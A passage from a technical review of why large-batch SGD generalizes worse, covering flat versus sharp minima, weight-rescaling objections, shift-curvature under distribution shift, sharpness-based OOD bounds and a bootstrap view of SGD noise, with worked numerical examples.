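| ResNet-20 | 8,192 | 613 | 0.399 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 128 | 9.3 | 0.180 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 8,192 | 19.0 | 0.306 |

In both networks, the larger batch gave a sharper solution and a wider generalization gap. For the Wide-ResNet, the solution was sharper even though Balsubramani scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, making it eight times as high for the larger batch. The training losses differed by only about 12% on average, so the difference in the gap did not come from how well the networks fitted the training data.

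But sharpness and the gap could both change with batch size without one causing the other. Balsubramani therefore compared 20 runs of ResNet-20 that shared a batch size and differed only in random seed, and found no correlation between the two. This is weak evidence against a link, because the runs were so similar. The standard deviation of their test errors was only 16 images out of 10,000, less than the chance variation expected from the choice of test images. With 20 runs, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, so it could easily have missed a weaker one.

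Changing the optimizer can reverse the relationship between flatness and generalization. Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each weight's update, found the flattest solutions in the Wide-ResNet experiments, with an average λ between 0.6 and 1.7, compared with 9 to 103 for Adam and SGD with momentum. But it also had the widest train-test gap, at 0.52 to 0.58 compared with 0.18 to 0.32.

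Lion's low sharpness probably reflects very confident predictions. The curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs depends on 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. If a network choosing between two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, this quantity is 0.18. If that probability rises to 0.999, the quantity drops to 0.002, although the predicted class is the same. Lion's training loss was far lower than that of the other optimizers, so its solutions would look flat for this reason alone. Cohen and colleagues also saw sharpness fall as the network became more confident at the end of full-batch training with this type of loss.

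High confidence also raises the loss on misclassified test images, which widens the gap in loss without necessarily reducing accuracy. Lion's test error was no higher than Adam's. When Lion is excluded, eight of the nine correlations across optimizers had the sign that the flatness explanation predicts, but there were too few runs to rule out chance.

In another of Balsubramani's comparisons, whether flatter solutions generalised better depended on whether the measure was test error or the train-test gap. In 50-epoch runs of ResNet-20, SGD with momentum gave much flatter solutions than plain SGD, with λ of 158 to 202 instead of around 1,000. The flatter solutions had lower test error, at about 9.2% compared with 11.5%, but a wider train-test gap.

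### Changing sharpness without changing the network

A more basic objection is that two networks can compute the same function and still differ in sharpness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) makes this argument for networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

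Take a network with two positive weights, w₁ and w₂, that outputs w₂ × w₁ × x for positive x. Suppose that the only training example has x = 1 and a correct answer of 1, and that the loss is ½ × (w₁w₂ − 1)². Any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly. At such a pair, the Hessian is

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **w₁** | w₂² | 1 |
| **w₂** | 1 | w₁² |

Its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The table compares two solutions.

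| w₁ | w₂ | Output for x = 1 | Largest eigenvalue | Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 0.5 |

The two networks make identical predictions for every input, so they generalize equally well, but one is 50 times as sharp as the other. If the sharper network had w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 0.01, it would be 5,000 times as sharp.

Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum of a ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian, rescaling the weights can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λ, arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. In deep networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. It can also raise Keskar and colleagues' sharpness measure, by shrinking one layer until the search region includes the point where all that layer's weights are zero. The loss there is high because the network gives the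 same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues could not show the same problem for searches in random subspaces, where Keskar and colleagues also found large differences in sharpness between small-batch and large-batch minima.

This proves that high sharpness does not by itself cause poor generalization. Sharpness could still be a useful predictor, because SGD may never reach such lopsided solutions, and among the solutions it does reach, the flatter ones may still tend to generalize better.

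Balsubramani's measurements suggest that rescaling matters in practice too. Rescaling the weights of one trained Wide-ResNet without changing its predictions shifted a measure based on the logarithms of the largest eigenvalues by up to 99 units. The same measure had a range of 241 units across 12 networks trained with different optimizers.

Some sharpness measures do not change when the weights are rescaled, including the one proposed in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), but such measures do not necessarily predict generalization. Balsubramani calculated one such measure, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, for ResNet-20 runs with three optimizers. Its correlation with the train-test gap was about 0.6 at batch size 32, but between −0.60 and −0.76 at batch size 8,192. The large-batch runs were still far from fitting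 their training data after 50 epochs, which may explain the reversal.

### Flatter solutions without better accuracy

Kaur and colleagues tested sharpness as a predictor of test accuracy without rescaling any weights. They used ordinary training methods to make solutions flatter and checked whether accuracy improved.

In experiments that varied the learning rate at a batch size of 100, higher rates gave flatter solutions and better test accuracy, as the flatness explanation predicts. At a batch size of 5,000, higher rates also gave flatter solutions, but beyond some point accuracy stopped improving. Sharpness there was measured by λ, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which stayed close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Some small-batch solutions were much more accurate than large-batch solutions with similar values of λ. If small batches worked only by lowering λ, these solutions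 should have been about equally accurate.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) gave a similar result. Increasing the size of its uphill move made solutions flatter at both batch sizes, but accuracy improved only at 100 and stayed the same or fell slightly at 5,000. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that SAM helps little when all the examples in a large batch share one uphill move. However, SAM helped at both batch sizes in a VGG-11 with batch normalization.

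Kaur and colleagues found two other mismatches:

- **Dropout**, which randomly switches off units during training, made a fully connected network flatter the more they used it. On Fashion-MNIST, a little dropout improved accuracy. Switching off 70% of the units gave a flatter solution than switching off 10%, but a less accurate one.
- **Batch normalization** changed test accuracy substantially while leaving λ about the same at most learning rates. It helped at high learning rates and hurt at low ones.

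These results concern only the largest eigenvalue. A measure that combines all the eigenvalues might predict accuracy better, as Kaur and colleagues acknowledge.

Theory also gives no general rule that flatter minima generalize better. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved that the flattest solutions generalize for some combinations of data and networks with two layers of weights. For other combinations, some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, and methods that minimize sharpness fail. In a third group, such solutions also exist but the methods generalize anyway, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

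### More data, sharper minima

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, a 2025 paper with nearly the same title as Dinh and colleagues' paper, found that the link between flatness and accuracy depends on whether the training set stays the same. It measured flatness as the volume of the region around the trained weights where the training loss stays below a limit, usually 0.1. The researchers moved away from the weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the loss crossed the limit. In the two-weight example, this volume is the same for every rescaled version of the network, but the paper does not establish this for larger networks.

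On a fixed set of MNIST images, training with smaller batches gave higher test accuracy and led to solutions with larger volumes. SAM also increased the volume and modestly improved accuracy. Both results are consistent with the flatness explanation. But among 50 runs that differed only in their starting weights, the link between volume and accuracy was noisy and varied with the task and the amount of data.

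The pattern reversed when the researchers compared training sets of different sizes. A network trained on 60 MNIST images reached 67.5% test accuracy, while the same network trained on 60,000 images reached 97.7%. Both fitted the 60 images. When the researchers measured both volumes using only those 60 images, the less accurate network had by far the larger volume. The same was true of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

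According to the paper, this happens because training is more likely to find solutions with a larger volume. With 60 images, many solutions fit, and training usually ends at a large one. The solutions that generalize best also fit, but they are so small that training almost never finds them. Adding images raises the loss at the large, inaccurate solutions and shrinks them until a better solution is the largest one left.

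Sharpness alone does not make a solution generalize well. Adding mislabelled images to the training set also produced small solutions, and these generalized badly. The paper suggests that most sharp solutions are poor and a few are excellent. A small batch can favour a flatter solution among those that fit the existing data, but this is a different kind of improvement from adding more data.

Even with a fixed training set, flatter minima do not always generalise better. The researchers trained a network to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around to zero after 96. Extending training from 500 to 5,000 epochs barely changed the training loss, but test accuracy rose greatly while the volume steadily shrank. The researchers suggest that the network eventually learned a simple rule that reflects the cyclic structure of the problem, and that a simple rule can require precisely set weights.

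## Why curvature costs accuracy when training and test data differ

The evidence so far ties flatness to test accuracy only loosely. There is still reason to expect curvature to matter, because training and test losses have their minima in slightly different places, and the same displacement raises the test loss more in a narrow valley than in a wide one. Keskar and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical sketch but did not measure the displacement. Bradley and colleagues expressed the idea as a formula and measured its terms.

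### The cost of a displaced minimum

Let s be the displacement from a training minimum to the nearest test minimum, and let C be the curvature of the test loss at that test minimum. The slope of the test loss is zero there, so over short distances the loss rises with the square of the distance:

test loss at the training minimum ≈ test loss at the test minimum + ½ × C × s²

The last term is the cost of shift-curvature. The table gives its value in three cases.

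| Curvature C | Displacement s | Extra test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At equal displacement, the loss rises ten times as much for the sharp minimum as for the flat one. But it rises less for a sharp minimum with a displacement of 0.02 than for a flat one with a displacement of 0.1, so the increase depends on both curvature and displacement.

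In a network with many weights, s is a list of displacements, one for each weight, and C is the Hessian of the test loss. The extra loss becomes ½ × s′Cs, which is half the squared length of the displacement times the curvature along the line between the two minima. A displacement of the same length therefore adds more loss in a direction of high curvature than in one of low curvature. Since nobody knows its direction during training, Bradley and colleagues argue for low curvature in every direction.

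*ZENITH* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which the extra loss is at most ½ × λ × |s|², where λ is the largest eigenvalue. The extra loss reaches this maximum only if the displacement points along the steepest direction. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss rises steeply in only a few directions, so a displacement in a random direction would add far less loss. *ZENITH* also calls the maximum a penalty for distribution shift, although its derivation assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

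### Where training actually ends

SGD does not stop exactly at a training minimum. Its noise scatters the final weights, and the centre of the scatter can lie slightly to one side of the minimum because the noise is stronger in some places than in others. Bradley and colleagues therefore add two terms. The bias b is the displacement from the centre of the scatter to the training minimum, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights around that centre. For runs that end in the same valley, the average test loss is about

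test loss at the test minimum + ½ × (s + b)′C(s + b) + ½ × Tr(ΣC)

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For one weight with C = 100 and s = 0.1, a bias of 0.02 in the same direction raises the cost from 0.5 to 0.72, and the same bias in the opposite direction lowers it to 0.32. A variance of 0.001 in the final weight adds another 0.05.

The bias and the variance both shrink in proportion to the temperature, while s depends on the data. Bradley and colleagues conclude that at low temperatures, the displacement between the minima may be the main way curvature raises the test loss.

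Scatter does not always raise the loss less in flat valleys. High curvature makes each deviation raise the loss more, but it also keeps the weights closer to the minimum. For a single weight and a small learning rate, the two effects cancel, and scatter raises the loss by about a quarter of the temperature times the gradient variance, whatever the curvature.

### Why rescaling does not change the cost

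Dinh and colleagues objected that rescaling the weights changes sharpness but not predictions. Their objection does not apply to the increase in test loss from shift-curvature, because rescaling changes the displacement and the curvature in ways that cancel.

For example, suppose the network with two weights, which outputs w₁ × w₂ × x, is tested on the same input it was trained on, x = 1, but the correct answer is now 1.1 instead of 1. Both solutions in the table output 1, so both have a test loss of ½ × 0.1² = 0.005.

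| w₁ | w₂ | Curvature | Distance to the nearest test minimum | ½ × C × s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 2 | about 0.07 | about 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 100 | about 0.01 | about 0.005 |

The second solution is 50 times as sharp, but its test minimum is only a seventh as far away. Bradley and colleagues proved that rescaling also leaves the bias and scatter terms unchanged, as long as the displacements are small. However, the proof covers the complete terms rather than curvature alone, so a developer who knows only the training curvature still cannot tell which of two networks will do better.

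When a network has more weights than test examples, its test minima can form a curve. In the example, every pair of weights whose product is 1.1 fits the test example. Moving along this curve doesn't change the test loss, and Bradley and colleagues count only the part of the displacement that does. The shape of the curve also affects how far an old solution is from the new minima. If a change in the data moves a straight line of minima by a distance r in a random direction, an old solution ends up 2r/π, or about 0.64r, from the new line on average. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) worked out how this average changes when the line is curved, but found that the result does not settle whether more strongly curved sets of minima generalize better or worse.

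### Measurements on CIFAR-10

To measure the terms, Bradley and colleagues trained a VGG16 and a ResNet10 on CIFAR-10, both without batch normalization or augmented images. Each experiment had four stages:

1. They trained the network with SGD at a chosen temperature. The batch size was always 100, so the learning rate set the temperature. Runs at lower temperatures lasted for more epochs.
2. From the resulting weights, they continued training on the training set at an extremely low temperature to reach the training minimum.
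3. They went back to the weights from the first stage and trained on the test set instead, again at an extremely low temperature, to reach a test minimum.
4. They computed both losses along the straight line between the two minima and fitted a parabola to each.

Higher temperatures led to flatter minima along this line, in both the training and the test loss. They also raised the training loss at the training minimum and the test loss at the test minimum. Test loss at the training minimum still fell, because shift-curvature decreased by more than the loss at the test minimum increased. In both networks, shift-curvature contributed more to the test loss than the loss at the test minimum did.

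As temperature rose, the displacement lengthened for the VGG16 and shortened for the ResNet10. The VGG16's shift-curvature still fell, because its curvature fell enough to outweigh the longer displacement.

The formula's close match to the measured test loss mainly shows that the valley is roughly parabolic, because the parabola was fitted to the same stretch of test loss that the formula was then tested on. The search for the test minimum also started close to the training minimum, which made a nearby test minimum likely. The stronger evidence is that shift-curvature fell with temperature in both networks.

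These runs did not vary the batch size. In a separate experiment, Bradley and colleagues trained a VGG9 with batches of 4,096, then continued for 1,000 epochs at various batch sizes and learning rates. Test loss fell as temperature rose, and the curves for different batch sizes nearly coincided. This supports applying the result to batch size, although they did not measure shift-curvature in this experiment and the runs with smaller batches took more steps.

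### Trading depth for width

Bradley and colleagues explain the rise in training loss with a model of where SGD ends up. If the gradient noise has a variance of 1 everywhere, the probability that a run ends in a valley with lowest loss U and curvature C is proportional to exp(−2U/T)/√C, where T is the temperature. This probability depends almost entirely on the valley's depth when the temperature is low, but width matters more as the temperature rises.

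The numbers below are invented. A narrow valley has a lowest loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and a wide one has a lowest loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 10. The test loss is displaced by 0.1 from the training loss. The losses include the increase caused by scatter, which is T/4 in both valleys.

| Temperature | Runs ending in the wide valley | Average training loss | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
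| 0.02 | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.055 | 0.420 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 0.137 | 0.358 |
| 1 | 72% | 0.322 | 0.498 |

As the temperature rises, training loss rises steadily, while test loss falls and then rises, as in the experiments that found an optimum amount of noise. The benefit depends on one valley being deeper and another being wider. In simulations where the deepest valley was also the widest, or where there was only one valley, Bradley and colleagues found that a higher temperature only raised the test loss.

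The model assumes a constant learning rate and a run long enough for the weight distribution to stop changing. For networks with more weights than training examples, it also requires weight decay and artificial noise in every direction. In real networks the noise varies with the weights, so SGD favours the deep and flat regions of a related function, not of the training loss.

### The displacement came from sampling

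The displacement in these experiments could have come from sampling shift or from a slight distribution shift between CIFAR-10's standard training and test images.

Bradley and colleagues separated these two causes by merging the training and test images, shuffling them and splitting them again at random, 25 times. This removes any difference in distribution between the standard sets, so test loss should have dropped if there had been one, but it did not change significantly. When they instead trained on smaller subsets of the data, test loss rose while training loss stayed low, as expected if sampling caused the displacement.

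The CIFAR-10 measurements therefore support the argument only for sampling shift. They contain no detectable distribution shift, so they do not directly test whether low curvature helps when the distribution changes.

Gomez-Uribe's later theory splits the average train-test gap into two parts, which shows why results about sampling shift don't automatically extend to a change in the underlying distribution. The first part comes from how the trained weights depend on the particular training sample. The second is the difference between the true losses under the training and test distributions, averaged over the weights that training produces. Gomez-Uribe set the second part to zero and reshuffled CIFAR-10 for every random seed, so the optimum temperature in that work also concerns sampling shift.

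Large-batch networks might have a weakness that ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure. When Keskar and colleagues trained with augmented images, large batches reached about the same test accuracy as small ones, but the large-batch minima were still sharp, with values between 103 and 469 on their measure. They took this as a sign that the networks were sensitive to images found in neither the training set nor the test set, but they did not test them on such images.

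### What the argument needs under distribution shift

Low curvature helps on data from a new distribution only if the test loss has a minimum near the training minimum and is low there. The two minima must be close enough for a parabola to approximate the loss, and the distance between them must not grow too much as curvature falls.

The link between curvature and accuracy assumes that the test loss has a minimum near the training minimum. This is likely when both datasets are large samples from one distribution, but there may be no such minimum when the test data come from a new domain. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) gives an example with four squares arranged in a two-by-two block. The training data cover only the left-hand squares, where points in the upper square are positive and points in the lower one are negative. The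 right-hand squares follow the same rule in one version and the opposite rule in another, which makes a checkerboard. The best solution for the test data differs between the versions, but the training loss is the same, so neither its curvature nor any other property of it can be used to determine which version applies.

Evidence from trained networks is less clear. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found no rise in loss between two networks that started from the same pretrained weights, which suggests that both ended in the same flat valley. But both had trained on the same new task, so the result does not show that minima for different distributions lie close together. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) trained networks on satellite images taken in different bands of light. It found almost no barrier between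 the solutions, yet networks halfway between them lost up to 15% accuracy on test data that contained both bands. The drop was largest for bands far apart in frequency.

The parabola describes the loss only near the test minimum, so the argument requires a small displacement between the two minima. Further away, the loss may level off or fall into another valley, and the curvature at the test minimum is then a poor guide to the loss at the training minimum. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proves that, for a smooth loss and a small change in the data, some change in the weights produces the same average loss on the original data as the change in the data does. This does not guarantee a small displacement, because many different weight changes can produce the same average loss, and the proof does not locate the new minimum.

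**A displacement that does not grow too much as curvature falls.** Keskar and colleagues' sketch moves the whole test loss sideways by the same distance in both valleys. A change in the data could instead tilt the loss. Suppose it gives the test loss a slope g at the training minimum. In a parabola with curvature C, the test minimum is then g/C away, and the extra loss is

½ × C × (g/C)² = g²/(2C)

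Now the flat minimum costs more.

| What is the same in both valleys | Extra loss at C = 10 | Extra loss at C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement of 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Slope of 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Flatness helps only if the displacement grows more slowly than 1/√C as the curvature C falls. For example, if the curvature falls to a tenth of its original value, the displacement can grow by a factor of up to 3.2 before the advantage disappears. The displacement in Bradley and colleagues' VGG16 stayed within this limit. The two solutions of the two-weight network are exactly at the limit, so the flatter one has no advantage.

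For sampling shift, an old statistical formula predicts the outcome. The difference between the average slope over N training examples and the true average has a variance of v/N, where v is the variance of the slopes of individual examples. Replacing g² with v/N gives an extra test loss of v/(2CN). The training loss looks too good by the same amount, because training fitted the weights to those particular examples, so the expected train-test gap is v/(CN). With many weights it is

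Tr(H⁻¹ × gradient covariance)/N

where H is the Hessian. This is the Takeuchi information criterion. If gradient variance is proportional to curvature, the two cancel, and making a minimum flatter does not change the gap at all.

Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, tested the criterion on five small models and three image data sets, with several learning rates and training-set sizes and with batch sizes of 64 and 512. They shrank the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels to compute the matrices exactly. The criterion predicted the train-test gap very well, and the trace of the Hessian much less well. They computed both from test data, so the experiment explains the gap more than it helps predict it in advance. They also found that the Hessian and the gradient covariance soon pointed in nearly the same directions. The gradients therefore vary most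 in the steep directions, so the displacements caused by sampling are not in random directions.

*Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) proposes a measure of flatness consistent with this account, a soft version of the Hessian's rank that roughly counts the directions with appreciable curvature rather than summing their curvature. The measure captures the expected generalization gap for a network whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, provided that its errors and confidence are unrelated to how its outputs respond to the weights. For other networks, it is reliable only if they are not too confident.

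A flat solution can still have a high test loss if the nearest test minimum is high. If that minimum has a loss of 0.6 and shift-curvature adds 0.05, the total is 0.65. This is worse than a sharp solution with a test minimum of 0.1 and 0.5 added by shift-curvature, which totals 0.6. A network that identifies shapes by their colour could be flat but have a high test minimum when colours and shapes no longer go together, because small changes to its weights may leave it relying on colour.

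Flatness can even be a sign that a network has learned almost nothing. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained networks on several biological prediction tasks. In some of these networks, nearly all the internal units had stopped responding. Those networks gave almost the same output for every input and had the lowest possible sharpness.

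In the same experiments, one shift reversed the expected relationship. The task was to predict the fitness of protein variants, and every test variant was fitter than any in the training set. Among networks of the same size and shape, the sharper ones had lower test loss (correlation −0.76). On a constructed shift in a chemical data set, the correlation was only −0.05. One possible reason for the reversal is that, with squared error, a network whose outputs respond strongly to its weights has high curvature and may also be better at predicting values beyond the training range. Nagarsekar and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay, among other settings, but not the batch size.

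Different kinds of shift put different conditions at risk. The entries below follow from the formula, not from experiments.

| Difference between training and test data | Condition most at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finite samples of one distribution | Displacement must not grow too much as curvature falls | Large samples make the other conditions likely |
| Blurred or noisy inputs | Displacement must be small | Stronger corruption moves the minimum further |
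| New proportions of subgroups | Displacement must be small | A rare subgroup has few training examples, so its minimum is uncertain |
| Spurious correlation | Test minimum must be low | Nearby solutions may rely on the same misleading feature |
| New domain | A test minimum must be nearby | Training data may not determine the right answers there |

### A bound based on sharpness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, take a route that does not need a nearby test minimum. They divide all possible examples, meaning inputs together with their labels, into K cells. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the loss on the new distribution is at most

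training loss + M × d + 2ε + 3M × √((2K × ln 2 + 2 × ln(2/δ))/n)

Here M is the largest possible loss and n is the number of examples in each sample. The distance d is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between the cell's share of the training examples and its share of the test examples. For example, if two cells hold 50% and 50% of the training examples but 80% and 20% of the test examples, then d = 0.6. The robustness constant ε is the largest difference in loss between two examples in the same cell.

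Zou and colleagues proved that ε is small when one measure of sharpness, the trace of the Hessian times the squared length of the weights, is small. Scaling up the trained weights while scaling down the layer before them leaves this measure unchanged. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, where the first layer is random and fixed and only the output weights are trained. It also assumes that the loss varies smoothly within each cell, and that the training example with the highest loss in a cell lies close to a point where the loss is lowest. The result holds only with a certain probability over the random first layer.

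The bound suggests that flatness protects against small changes that keep an example in its cell, such as slight blur. If a new hospital's images fall into cells that were empty in training, or if colours and labels combine in new ways, d grows, and a flatter minimum does not offset the increase.

The bound is also loose. In one synthetic experiment, Zou and colleagues used 500 training examples and 1,000 cells. With δ = 0.05, the last term alone is then about five times M, the largest possible loss, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss. That term would fall below M only with more than 12,000 examples. Their bound was tighter than an older one that grows with network size, but neither would predict the actual loss in that setting.

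Their experiments are more informative than the bound, though the results could also have other explanations. In ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights, they trained on 50 examples and then gradually rotated the correct weights away from those used in training. A stronger penalty gave lower sharpness and a smaller rise in test loss. But the penalty adds curvature to the training loss, and their sharpness measure falls only because the weights shrink. Smaller weights give smaller predictions, which are less wrong when the correct answers change sign.

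Zou and colleagues compared the sharpness of neural networks with their OOD accuracy on rotated digits, pictures in four artistic styles and the Camelyon17 hospital slides. Flatter solutions tended to be more accurate on all three. The comparison covered 60 networks for each artistic style but only 18 for the hospital slides, and for both it measured only the last layer's sharpness. The networks differed in random seeds and training settings, so the flatter ones may have been better trained. None of the comparisons isolated the effect of batch size.

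## Small batches as resampling and data augmentation

Besides flatness, another possible explanation of the large-batch gap is that small batches resample the training data. Each small batch is a slightly different training set, and weights that suit many such sets may also suit new data. Small batches would then work somewhat like data augmentation, which randomly alters training examples, for example by cropping or mirroring images. Unlike augmentation, however, small batches only change the mix of training examples and never include any from outside the training set, which matters under distribution shift.

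### How the mix varies from batch to batch

Suppose 5% of the examples in a large training set belong to a subgroup, such as photographs taken at night. The subgroup's share of a random batch of B examples then has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95/B).

| | B = 20 | B = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the subgroup | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation of the share | 4.9 points | 0.49 points |
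| Batches with no member of the subgroup | 36% | practically none |
| Batches with a share of 15% or more | 8% | practically none |

Training uses each example once per epoch, so the subgroup makes up 5% of the examples over a full epoch at either batch size. A small batch makes the subgroup's weight uneven from step to step but doesn't increase it overall.

The uneven mix affects training only if the subgroup's gradients differ from the others. Suppose that, for one weight, the average slope is 11 in the subgroup and 1 elsewhere, so the full gradient is 1.5. A batch with no subgroup examples has a slope of about 1, and a batch that is 15% subgroup examples has a slope of about 2.5. If both groups had a slope of 1.5, the mix would make no difference. SGD's implicit penalty on gradient variance therefore favours weights at which the groups have similar gradients.

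### Augmentation and batch sampling as one procedure

Hanin and Sun (2020), in *How Data Augmentation affects Optimization for Linear Regression*, describe augmentation and batch sampling with the same mathematics. At each step t, the algorithm replaces the training set D with a random variant Dₜ and takes a gradient step on the loss of that variant. They define the proxy loss at step t as the average over all the variants that the algorithm could have drawn:

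proxy loss(w) = average over Dₜ of loss(w; Dₜ)

Dₜ contains altered examples under augmentation and is a random subset of D in batch SGD. The distribution of variants may change during training, for example when a developer gradually weakens the augmentation, so the proxy loss can change too.

Data augmentation can change which weights minimise the loss. Suppose a model with one weight predicts w × x, and its only training example has x = 1 and a correct answer of 1. The loss is (1 − w)², which is lowest at w = 1. Adding random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.25 to x changes the expected loss to (1 − w)² + 0.25w², which is lowest at w = 0.8.

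Suppose there are two examples, with losses (1 − w)² and (3 − w)², and each batch contains one of them. One batch pulls the weight towards 1 and the other towards 3. The average of the two losses is still the ordinary training loss, which is lowest at w = 2. Hanin and Sun show that, for batch sampling in general, the proxy loss equals the training loss at every step and every batch size. Batch size changes how far individual steps scatter around the minimum of this loss, but doesn't move the minimum.

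In linear regression with more weights than examples, batch size does not affect which perfect fit SGD finds. Gradient steps move the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, so every batch size reaches the same solution from the same starting point. Adding noise to the inputs also shrinks the weights in the remaining directions. In a simulation with 100 examples and 400 inputs, Hanin and Sun reached the perfect fit with the smallest weights only when they slowly reduced both the learning rate and the added noise. Without added noise, training fitted the data but left the weights in those remaining directions at their starting values. With constant noise, training never fitted the data fully.

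These theorems address whether and how quickly training converges in linear regression. They do not address OOD accuracy, or even accuracy on new data from the training distribution, which Hanin and Sun left to future work. Any advantage of small batches must come from something linear regression lacks, such as a loss with many valleys, where gradient noise can move training from one good fit to another.

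### The bootstrap account

The bootstrap is a statistical method for judging how much an estimate would change with a different sample. A researcher with the heights of 100 people can draw 100 heights from that list at random, allowing repeats, and compute their average. After many repetitions, the spread of the averages shows roughly how uncertain the original average is.

*A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025) argues that SGD does something similar to bootstrap resampling. The variation between batch gradients indicates how far the solution would move if the training set had contained other examples, and SGD avoids places where that variation is large. This is an analogy, since ordinary SGD never computes the spread of its solutions. *Cheap Bootstrap for Fast Uncertainty Quantification of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lam and Wang, 2026) uses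 actual resampling to build confidence intervals around SGD's results.

The argument has four steps:

1. Replace one training example with a new one from the same distribution, train again with the same random choices, and record how far the final weights move. Lan and colleagues call the average of the squared movement, a matrix A, the algorithmic variability. They derive that the expected train-test gap is about ½ × Tr(HA), where H is the Hessian at the solution.
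2. The movement depends on how much the examples' gradients varied along the whole path of training. An upper bound on it has two parts. One is the variance of the gradients in the population from which the examples came. The other is how far the gradients of the examples that SGD actually used lay from the population average.
3. The covariance of the batch gradients, multiplied by B, estimates the population variance in the first part. The two converge as the training set grows.
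4. SGD's implicit penalty lowers this variance, and with it the first part of the bound.

Multiplying by B in step 3 cancels the effect of batch size, so large and small batches give estimates of the same quantity. The advantage of small batches comes from step 4, where the penalty's strength is proportional to η/B.

Step 1 needs a stronger assumption than the one Lan and colleagues state. They assume that the full gradient is nearly zero at the end of training, but their proof uses the gradients of individual examples, which can be large even when their average is zero. For example, suppose we estimate the average of N numbers with variance v, using the loss ½ × (w − z)² for each number z. Training ends at their mean, and the expected train-test gap is v/N. Replacing one number changes the mean by only 1/N of the change in that number, so the formula gives v/N², which is too small by a factor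 of N. The decomposition is more plausible for networks that fit every training example almost perfectly.

### A deeper, wider and worse minimum

Lan and colleagues illustrated the idea with an experiment with only two weights. They made 30 candidate loss functions, each with a dip at the point (7, 7). Each function also had either a bump (with 35% probability) or another dip at one of eight other points. They used the average of all 30 functions as the test loss. For each training set, they drew 30 functions from the candidates with repeats allowed, so some appeared several times and others not at all.

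Dips in a training set can cluster by chance at a point where the full population has no good minimum. In the example shown in detail, this created a spurious minimum at (7, 1). It was deeper and wider than the minimum at (7, 7) and had smaller gradients around it, but SGD still settled at (7, 7), where the functions were consistent with each other.

Lan and colleagues compared SGD with full-batch gradient descent and with gradient descent plus Gaussian noise that did not depend on the data. They ran each method for 200 steps from 100 starting points with the same learning-rate schedule. The average test loss was 5.33 for SGD and between 11 and 14 for the other two. They also show a deliberately chosen starting point from which SGD generalized badly.

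The experiment's design favours the explanation, because the only minimum shared by all the functions is also the right answer. In a real data set, examples can share a misleading feature. The experiment still shows that SGD can leave a minimum that looks better judged by its depth and width, and that noise unrelated to the data did not have the same effect in this setting.

In the simulations in *Towards Understanding the Importance of Noise in Training Neural Networks* (2019), gradient descent with artificial noise escaped a spurious optimum in all 1,000 runs, as did SGD, while plain gradient descent from random starting points was trapped in up to about 500. This seems to contradict the last point, but the spurious optimum had a higher training loss than the solution the noisy runs found. Any kind of noise may be enough to escape a poor fit. Moving from a good fit to one that generalizes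 better is harder, and probably requires noise that carries information about the examples.

### Tests of the two regularizers

If SGD restrains only part of the bound, adding explicit penalties for both parts should help further. Lan and colleagues tested two:

- The first penalizes the average squared distance between each example's gradient and the full gradient.
- The second penalizes the same squared distance, but only for the example or batch used in the current step.

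In the two-weight experiment, adding the second penalty to SGD led to good generalization even from the starting point where plain SGD had failed.

A second test used sparse regression, in which only five of 100 inputs affected the answer. The model multiplied two weights for each input, which makes the loss non-convex, and was trained on 40 examples. Both penalties usually lowered the test loss compared with plain SGD. The best test loss was 14% lower with both penalties together, the first at half the strength of the second, than with the first alone.

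It is unclear why the second penalty added anything. Averaged over all the examples a step could use, the two penalties are equal except in strength. The 14% improvement comes from comparing the best results over a range of strengths, so a stronger penalty probably doesn't explain it. The second penalty's extra randomness, or its link to the example used in the same step, may have helped.

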